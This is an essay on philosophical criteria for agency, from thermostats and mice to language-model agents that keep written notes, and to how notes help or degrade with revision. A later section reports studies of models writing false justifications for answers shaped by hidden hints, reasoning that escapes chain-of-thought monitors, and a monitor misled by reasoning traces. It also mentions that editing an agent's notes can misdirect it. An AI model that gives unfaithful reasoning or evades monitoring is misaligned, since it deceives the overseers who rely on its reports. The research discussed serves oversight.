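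A different criterion depends on neither memory nor the origin of goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

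They illustrate the definition with a mouse on the middle one of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The chances of reaching the cheese are:

choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

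choosing left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change over many trials should choose left. It should also choose left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice worsens until the mouse slips three times out of four.

An animal might change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to consequences, so Kenton and colleagues add a check. Suppose the experimenter puts the mouse on the same square whichever way it chooses. The position of the cheese then gives the mouse no reason to prefer either choice. If the mouse still switches sides when the cheese moves, it may only be following the smell. Kenton and colleagues count a behaviour as a decision only if it stops responding to such changes once it has no effects.

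They apply the definition to a thermostat by imagining that the heater cools the room. In the room described earlier, where it is 5°C outside, each ten minutes of running would then remove 2 degrees:

next T = T − 0.1 × (T − 5) − 2h

At 18°C the thermostat switches the machine on, and the room falls to 14.7°C. That is still below 20°C, so the machine stays on and the room falls to 11.7°C, heading towards −15°C. With the machine off, the room would have fallen only to 5°C. The thermostat does not change its rule, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

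Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to programs trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The training process is an agent, but the finished program generally is not, because its policy no longer changes. Language models raise a similar question, since their connections usually stay fixed after training. Kenton and colleagues regard this focus on the training process as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But it also makes the criterion very easy for manufactured things to meet. A carpenter would cut a thicker doorstop for a wider gap, so the doorstop and the carpenter together meet the criterion, even though only the carpenter adapts.

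With a small addition, the thermostat could pass the test on its own. If the room cooled while the machine was running, a two-position switch could flip and reverse the thermostat's rule. The device would then adapt to being connected to a cooler, using one bit of memory and no symbols. However, an analyst could treat the switch position as an input. The device's policy would then be a single fixed rule based on temperature and switch position, which is the same point Ashby made about memory. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the analyst includes, and that the level of detail may affect whether the analyst finds an agent.

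The criterion also does not settle where one agent ends and another begins. Some learning programs have a "critic", which predicts rewards, and an "actor", which uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues' method finds two agents in a detailed description of such a program and one in a coarser description. When a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, the method wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent.

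On this criterion, agency is a kind of dependence. The mouse's policy depends on where the cheese is and how slippery the floor is, while the rock's shape depends on neither. An agent that adapts well also needs information about how the world works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who changes her treatment policy when the pattern of disease in a population changes. From these changes, an analyst can work out how common two hidden diseases are and whether one causes the other. In simulations, the method identified the causal structure accurately even for agents that could make fairly serious mistakes. Such information is a representation in the broad sense, but it need not consist of symbols, because the result holds however the agent stores it.

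### Alternatives in a deterministic machine

An agent could meet any of these criteria even if it could never have acted differently. Rocha's premise that a state-determined system has no alternatives might therefore still seem to rule out agency in deterministic machines.

The philosopher Christian List disputed this kind of reasoning in *Free Will, Determinism, and the Possibility of Doing Otherwise* (2014). He distinguished a person's physical state from the state a psychologist would describe, which includes the person's beliefs, desires and options. Many physical states correspond to the same psychological state. Suppose that physical states P and Q both correspond to psychological state A, and that the laws of physics lead from P to the person drinking tea and from Q to the person drinking coffee. Each physical state has only one possible future, but A can lead to either drink. List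 argued that being able to do otherwise depends on what is possible at the level of the agent, where the person has two alternatives.

An opponent can object that List gets these alternatives by leaving things out of the description. If only its angle is recorded, Ashby's pendulum can go from 10 degrees to either −24 or 3, but nobody thinks it has a choice. On this view, a person in state P could not have drunk coffee, just as the pendulum could not have gone to the other angle.

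List can reply that the two descriptions are not equally good. A theory of pendulums that leaves out velocity is a bad one, whereas beliefs and desires are central to our best explanations of what people do. But this reply requires List to assume that people are best described as agents, so List's account cannot also be used to test which systems are agents.

List's account gives symbols no special role either. A wall-following robot has no stored symbols, yet the description "near the wall" leaves open how sharply it will turn next. A chess program may have no alternatives in List's sense. If the description of the program includes the scores it has given to thirty moves, and one score is the highest, only one move can follow. The program has then compared moves without being able to do otherwise. The noise source, by contrast, could always have produced a different output but never compares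 anything.

### Five cases

The table applies these criteria to five systems. The timer is digital and stores its schedule in a code, and the chess program searches through possible moves. The table has no column for List's account because all five systems would have alternatives under a coarse enough description.

| System | Stores decoupled symbols | Compares possible actions | Meets the three conditions | Adapts to changed consequences | Adapts if its creation process is included |
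|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with one threshold | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Timer with a stored schedule | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes, in its DNA | No | Yes, but disputed | Probably not | Yes, by natural selection |
| Wall-following robot | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | No | Only if somebody updates its rules | Yes |

The timer is the clearest evidence that independence is not enough for agency. Conditions in the room do not affect it, and its schedule stays the same until somebody rewrites it. But the only criterion it meets is storing symbols, unless its designers count as part of it. Although it is more independent than the thermostat, it is hard to see why that would make it more of an agent.

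The wall-following robot is no more independent than the thermostat, although many roboticists would call it an agent. Beer's definition, which Barandiaran and colleagues quote, covers anything with a body that acts in pursuit of goals, "internal or external", and keeps interacting with its surroundings over a long period. The robot qualifies because the goal may come from outside. Barandiaran and colleagues object that a system which only satisfies norms imposed from outside should not serve as a model of agency. Both sides treat the robot as fully coupled to the wall and disagree only about whether its goal has to be its own.

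Reversing the effect of the bacterium's swimming would probably send it away from food until it starved, just as the same change would make the thermostat freeze the room. Natural selection might eventually favour bacteria with the opposite response, so a population could adapt even though a single cell could not. Kenton and colleagues would then place the agency largely in the evolutionary process, while Barandiaran and colleagues place it in the cell, because the cell is what lives or dies.

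The criteria give the most conflicting results for the chess program. It is the only one of the five that compares possible actions, and it does so with stored symbols, so it is a strong agent by Rocha's definition. If stalemate, normally a draw, became a win for the player who forced it, the program would keep playing by the old rule until a programmer changed that rule in the code. It would then search again and choose different moves without any retraining. Kenton and colleagues expect an agent to adapt only to changes it knows about. But telling this program about the change means rewriting part of it, so one could argue that the programmer did some of the adapting.

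The program fails the three conditions because winning does not help it continue to exist. But losing a game does not threaten a human player's life either. Barandiaran and Moreno accept that an agent can fail at a cognitive purpose and still stay alive, and they argue that a mind needs norms beyond those of metabolism. A human player's wish to win could belong to a self-sustaining organisation of habits and interests, which repeated defeats might weaken. The program has no such organisation. A programmer might be able to supply one, for instance by making the program's strategies decay unless it used them to win.

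## Do language-model agents that keep written notes meet the criterion?

A chess program can compare moves only because a programmer wrote the rules of chess into it. Agents built on large language models take on tasks that nobody has formalised, such as answering a company's email, and many of them keep notes in ordinary text. They have most of the parts that Joslyn and Rocha wanted in a semiotic agent.

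A language model is a neural network that takes a text and predicts how it continues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is an ordinary computer program that prepares the text the model reads, processes its answers, calls outside tools and repeats the cycle until the agent completes its task.

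Suppose such an agent controls the heaters in an office building. The harness gives the model a text containing its instructions, its notes and the latest sensor readings. The model writes "heater 4 off", the harness switches off the heater and adds the new readings to the text, and the model continues from the updated text. After finding Room 4 unoccupied three Fridays in a row, the agent writes in its notes file, "Room 4 is empty on Fridays."

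### Checking the parts

The model's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, are decoupled from the agent's work because training sets them and they usually stay fixed afterwards. But they are a distributed memory, so even if the network has learned that offices empty early on Fridays, it doesn't store that fact as a separate entry that a program could copy or rewrite.

The context window is the text that the model reads at each step. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains how an early large model, GPT-3, used it. The model took in up to 2,048 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scored each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. The surrounding program picked one of the high-scoring tokens at random, favoring higher scores, added it to the text, and ran the model again. Barandiaran and Almendros call the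 model purely reactive because it stored nothing between runs. Its past affected it only through the text, much as the corridor robot's past affected it only through its position.

The text in the window changes at every step, but the notes file keeps the line about Room 4 until something rewrites it. The harness can also copy the file without running the model to interpret it, whereas the stored patterns in Rocha and Hordijk's cellular automata can't be copied without being interpreted. The file therefore meets the wording of Rocha's requirement for a decoupled memory.

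The agent's tool calls rely on a very simple code. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) discusses Coscientist, a 2023 system that carried out chemistry experiments with real laboratory equipment. When its model wrote "GOOGLE" followed by search terms, the program ran a web search. The programmers could have chosen any other word, so the commands form a construction code.

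The code that reads the notes is less regular. GPT-3 first used a table to replace each token with 12,288 numbers. The table gave a token the same numbers in every text, as a cell adds serine for the codon TCA in every gene. But in the 96 stages of processing that followed, the tokens affected one another. Those stages are more like the folding of a protein, which depends on the whole chain. The line about Room 4, for example, will have a different effect if the next line is "Disregard this after March".

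The loop lets the agent represent alternatives. A harness can have the model write several plans, assess each one and continue with the best, as in the Tree of Thought technique. The heating agent might write "leave heater 4 off" and "warm Room 4 in case of a meeting", and compare them before doing either. The agent as a whole therefore has a decoupled memory, a code that reads it and represented alternatives.

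Whether the notes are part of the agent is less clear. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on photographs and written notes. If the notes are outside the agent, the agent resembles the robot that turns left at painted arrows. Defining an agent as a model plus a harness makes it natural to count the notes as inside. A code distinguishes these agents no better than it distinguished bacteria, because thousands of the agents can run on copies of the same weights. Two such agents with the same instructions differ mainly in their notes.

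### One dependence for another

The note lets the agent leave the heater off on a Friday without checking whether anyone is in Room 4. What it does then depends on the occupancy readings from the three Fridays before it wrote the note, rather than on that day's reading. If a new team moves into the room, the note stays the same, like Shakey's statement about a door that somebody has since shut. Because the choice of tokens is random, this history does not completely determine what the agent does, but the noise source in the coin example was independent in that way too.

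The agent also depends on everyone who can edit its notes. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe a simulated town, built by Park and colleagues in 2023, in which language models controlled characters with their own stored memories. Users could act as a character's "inner voice" by changing the text its model read. Similarly, someone who changed "empty" to "occupied" in the heating agent's file could make it heat an unused room all winter without touching a sensor or heater.

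Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, measured how much notes help. Most of the researchers work at MemTensor, a company that develops memory systems. They used three public collections of long conversations, with 3,075 questions in total. The model DeepSeek Flash first condensed each conversation into notes of at most 4,096 bytes, or roughly 700 words, without seeing the questions. DeepSeek Flash and a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, then answered the questions with no history, with the notes, with passages found by keyword search in the conversation, with both notes and passages, or with the whole conversation.

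The scores run from 0 to 1 and are rounded to two decimal places. Each collection has its own scoring method, so the useful comparisons are within rows.

| Collection | Model | No history | Notes | Passages | Notes and passages | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | DeepSeek Flash | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| LoCoMo | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
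| LongMemEval-S | DeepSeek Flash | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| LongMemEval-S | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| PersonaMem | DeepSeek Flash | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| PersonaMem | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Notes raised the score in every row. Adding passages to the notes raised it further, although for DeepSeek Flash on PersonaMem the extra gain was small enough to be due to chance. On LoCoMo, both models did better with notes and passages than with the whole conversation, but only because of trick questions whose answers were not in the conversation. On the 1,540 answerable questions, scores were slightly higher with the whole conversation.

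Notes also reduced how much the agent had to read, provided that it used them often. On LoCoMo, which has 1,986 questions about ten conversations, DeepSeek Flash read about 2,300 tokens per question with notes and passages, compared with about 32,000 when it read the whole conversation. The 2,300 tokens include each question's share of the reading needed to write the notes. LongMemEval-S has one question per history, so notes did not reduce reading there.

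A note can also contain useful information and still do no good. In an example from Lin and colleagues, slightly simplified here, two facts, A and B, are each true half the time, independently of each other. A plan has to state whether A is true, whether B is true, and whether both are. Mistakes on these cost 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Without any information, the best guesses cost on average

1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8

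The last term is small because the guess "not both" is wrong only a quarter of the time. A note that records A removes the first term and lowers the average cost to 1/4. But if the model answers "no" to everything whenever either fact is missing, its cost is still 3/8. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) likewise distinguishes having a memory store from using it coherently. It proposes testing an agent by inserting facts that contradict later inputs and by varying how long the agent must wait before using a fact.

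Other notes help without containing any information about the answer. If a document is equally likely to be in any of four files, an agent that opens them one by one will open 2.5 on average to find it. If a note names the right file, the agent opens only one. Such a note is useful because it directs the agent back to its environment. This is closer to Brooks's idea of using the world as its own model than to Rocha's idea of detachment.

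### When revising notes does harm

Notes go out of date, so an agent has to revise them. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine copied its tape without interpreting it, but a language model that rewrites its notes has to interpret them and may leave something out. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that revised its notes to help with one project and dropped information about a report for another project. When the researchers added the old paragraph back unchanged, the model could use it again. The notes still fitted within their size limit, so the omission was not caused by lack of space.

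Lin and colleagues then tested revision in six simulated workspaces, each containing four projects. They changed the source material twice and measured the share of stored items that conflicted with the current sources or rules. They ran each workspace three times with each method, using DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash.

When DeepSeek Flash could edit everything, 12.8 per cent of the items were wrong after a single pass at each change. When it also reviewed its own work, 18.8 per cent were wrong. Each method had only 18 runs, so this is weak evidence that reviewing does harm. When it could edit only items that depended on the changed material, 5.6 per cent were wrong, with or without review. But this required an index of dependencies, and in one workspace the index always missed the same four links, so the first edit could not reach two outdated items. GLM-5.3-Flash made no lasting errors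 when it could edit everything, so the risk depends on the model as well as the method.

Making notes consistent can also make them worse. Suppose the heating agent's file contains the outdated line "Room 4 is empty on Fridays" and the correct instruction "Heat Room 4 on Fridays". If the agent removes the contradiction by changing the instruction, it will have two wrong lines that agree. Lin and colleagues found this kind of error in practice. Of 130 revisions that DeepSeek Flash proposed, 13 introduced new errors when the researchers accepted them in full.

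No revisions introduced new errors when the researchers accepted a change only if it, and everything it depended on, had passed a check against the current sources. But this rule also blocked some correct updates. For GLM-5.3-Flash, whose 114 proposed revisions had introduced no new errors, it raised the average share of wrong items from 1.3 to 1.8 per cent. With or without the rule, the notes stay accurate only if something keeps comparing them with the world.

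### Which alternatives decide the action?

If a harness scores written plans and discards all but the best, the written alternatives determine the action. Often, though, a model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and then gives an answer or a command. The written reasoning may not determine that answer or command.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications. An agent might similarly write down two plans and argue for one when something else had already determined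 its choice.

However, reasoning that leaves out the hint may still have affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

Models are also becoming better at reasoning without writing anything down. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability improves as the underlying model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. If a model gave every correct next token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 8. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence of this relationship.

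Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a model's architecture also help. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (Understanding AI) describes a recent change that lets OpenAI's models compute longer before they produce each token of reasoning. Fortune (2026) identifies the design used in GPT-6 Astra as a looped Transformer. Some safety researchers fear that other companies will take the technique further, until nobody can follow a model's reasoning.

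A model that can solve a problem without writing may still rely on its notes when it writes them, just as somebody who can multiply 17 by 6 in their head may still rely on paper when they have some. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect for this kind of reason. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning can detect misbehaviour far better than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, so the reasoning must often be related to what the model does.

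An agent's written reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked GPT-6 Astra for violations. It missed 19 per cent of them when it was given only the record of actions, and 51 per cent when it was also given the full reasoning. OpenAI did not disclose how many records the comparison covered or explain the difference.

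Training can strengthen the connection between reasoning and action. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that had high mutual information with their own output, and found that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer. But high mutual information does not show that the reasoning determined the answer, because reasoning written to justify a choice already made would also reveal a lot about that choice. As with the box and the lamp, an experimenter has to intervene by changing the written alternatives and checking whether the action changes.

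If the agent's choice depends on the alternatives it writes down, it is using symbols to compare possible actions, as Rocha required. If not, it may still have compared alternatives inside its network, as the Sokoban player did, with its notes serving only as a symbolic memory. The same agent might work one way for some decisions and the other way for others.

### Automaton or agent?

Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models can count as agents under a functionalist theory, which defines a mind by what its states do. A model can infer from a forecast of rain that somebody should take an umbrella, and under functionalism that kind of inference is what minds do. Barandiaran and Almendros reject the functionalist approach and apply the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran had earlier proposed with Di Paolo and Rohde.

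On individuality, they argue that a language model depends on people to build and maintain it, and that it is hard to say whether the agent would be the text, the weights or the hardware. On norms, they argue that its goals come from its training and that it doesn't risk breaking down if it fails to meet them. They consider the remaining condition, that an agent be the source of its interactions, partly met. A prompt starts the model, but its own output is fed back to it and so has some influence on what it does next. Extra memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and other agents can increase that influence. They conclude that a language model is an automaton, which can work unsupervised but doesn't set its own norms.

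They first published this argument in 2024 and revised it in 2025, and parts of it have dated. Their remarks about weak planning and poor benchmark scores describe the systems of that period, but their conclusion rests on arguments about individuality and norms, which do not depend on how capable the system is. They also wrote that a model never realises its mistakes unless somebody prompts it. A harness can now supply that prompt automatically, although they could reply that the norm then comes from the harness's programmer. Their description of the model as having no internal state does not apply if the notes count as part of the agent.

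Those arguments conflict with Rocha's criterion, which requires a memory that stays the same whatever the agent does. A file that can sit on a disk for years meets that requirement, but it fails Barandiaran's test for individuality because it does not need the agent to sustain it. A programmer could change this by deleting every note that the agent had not used for a month. A note such as "check the boiler first" would then survive only if it kept producing the behaviour that renewed it. That is close to what Barandiaran and Almendros mean by a self-sustaining habit, but the change would make the agent's memory less stable.

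Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose a threshold for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. An agent's actions and goals must depend on its environment, on an extendable set of abilities, and on what it has learned and done as an individual. It must also develop new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack open food with a stone may start trying to crack open other things. On this account, an action is an agent's own partly because it depends on that agent's history. Rocha's remark that an agent may decide against the natural course of its environment suggests nearly the opposite.

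In 2024, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that language models were not agents yet, but they expected somebody to soon combine two designs that each had some of the elements of agency. The characters in the simulated town stored their experiences, drew conclusions from them such as "I like music", and changed their plans when another character invited them to a party. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought these characters could count as genuine agents, but only inside the simulation. Coscientist acted in a real laboratory, but after each experiment its program erased what it had learned.

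Upreti and colleagues now describe memory and tools as standard parts of language-model agents, and some of these agents have memory that persists between sessions. The lack of a lasting history is therefore no longer a general reason to deny that such systems are agents. New goals are harder to assess. If the heating agent noticed that cleaners were leaving a door open and began sending them reminders, it would have acquired a new goal, but one that served its original instructions. That may not disqualify the goal, since the monkey's interest in cracking things open also began as a way to get food.

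Others set a lower threshold for agency or none at all. The philosopher Luciano Floridi regards systems like GPT as "agency without intelligence" because they can act without outside control. Barandiaran and Almendros, who discuss his view, object that an output is not automatically an action, just as someone blown towards a bicycle by the wind has not reached for it. Symons and Abumusab, whom Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil cite, would drop thresholds and study agency as a matter of degree.

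Van Duijn and colleagues use a practical definition, in which agents act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt their policy. The heating agent could meet this definition without any change to its weights. If someone rewired heater 4 so that it cooled the room, the agent could notice the falling temperature, write "heater 4 now cools" in its notes and stop using it for heat. The thermostat failed this test when Kenton and colleagues imagined reversing its heater. The agent would have changed how it used the heater because the heater's effects had changed, although an analyst could still treat the notes as an input to one fixed rule, as with the thermostat's reversing switch. The agent would have made this change by becoming more dependent on its surroundings.
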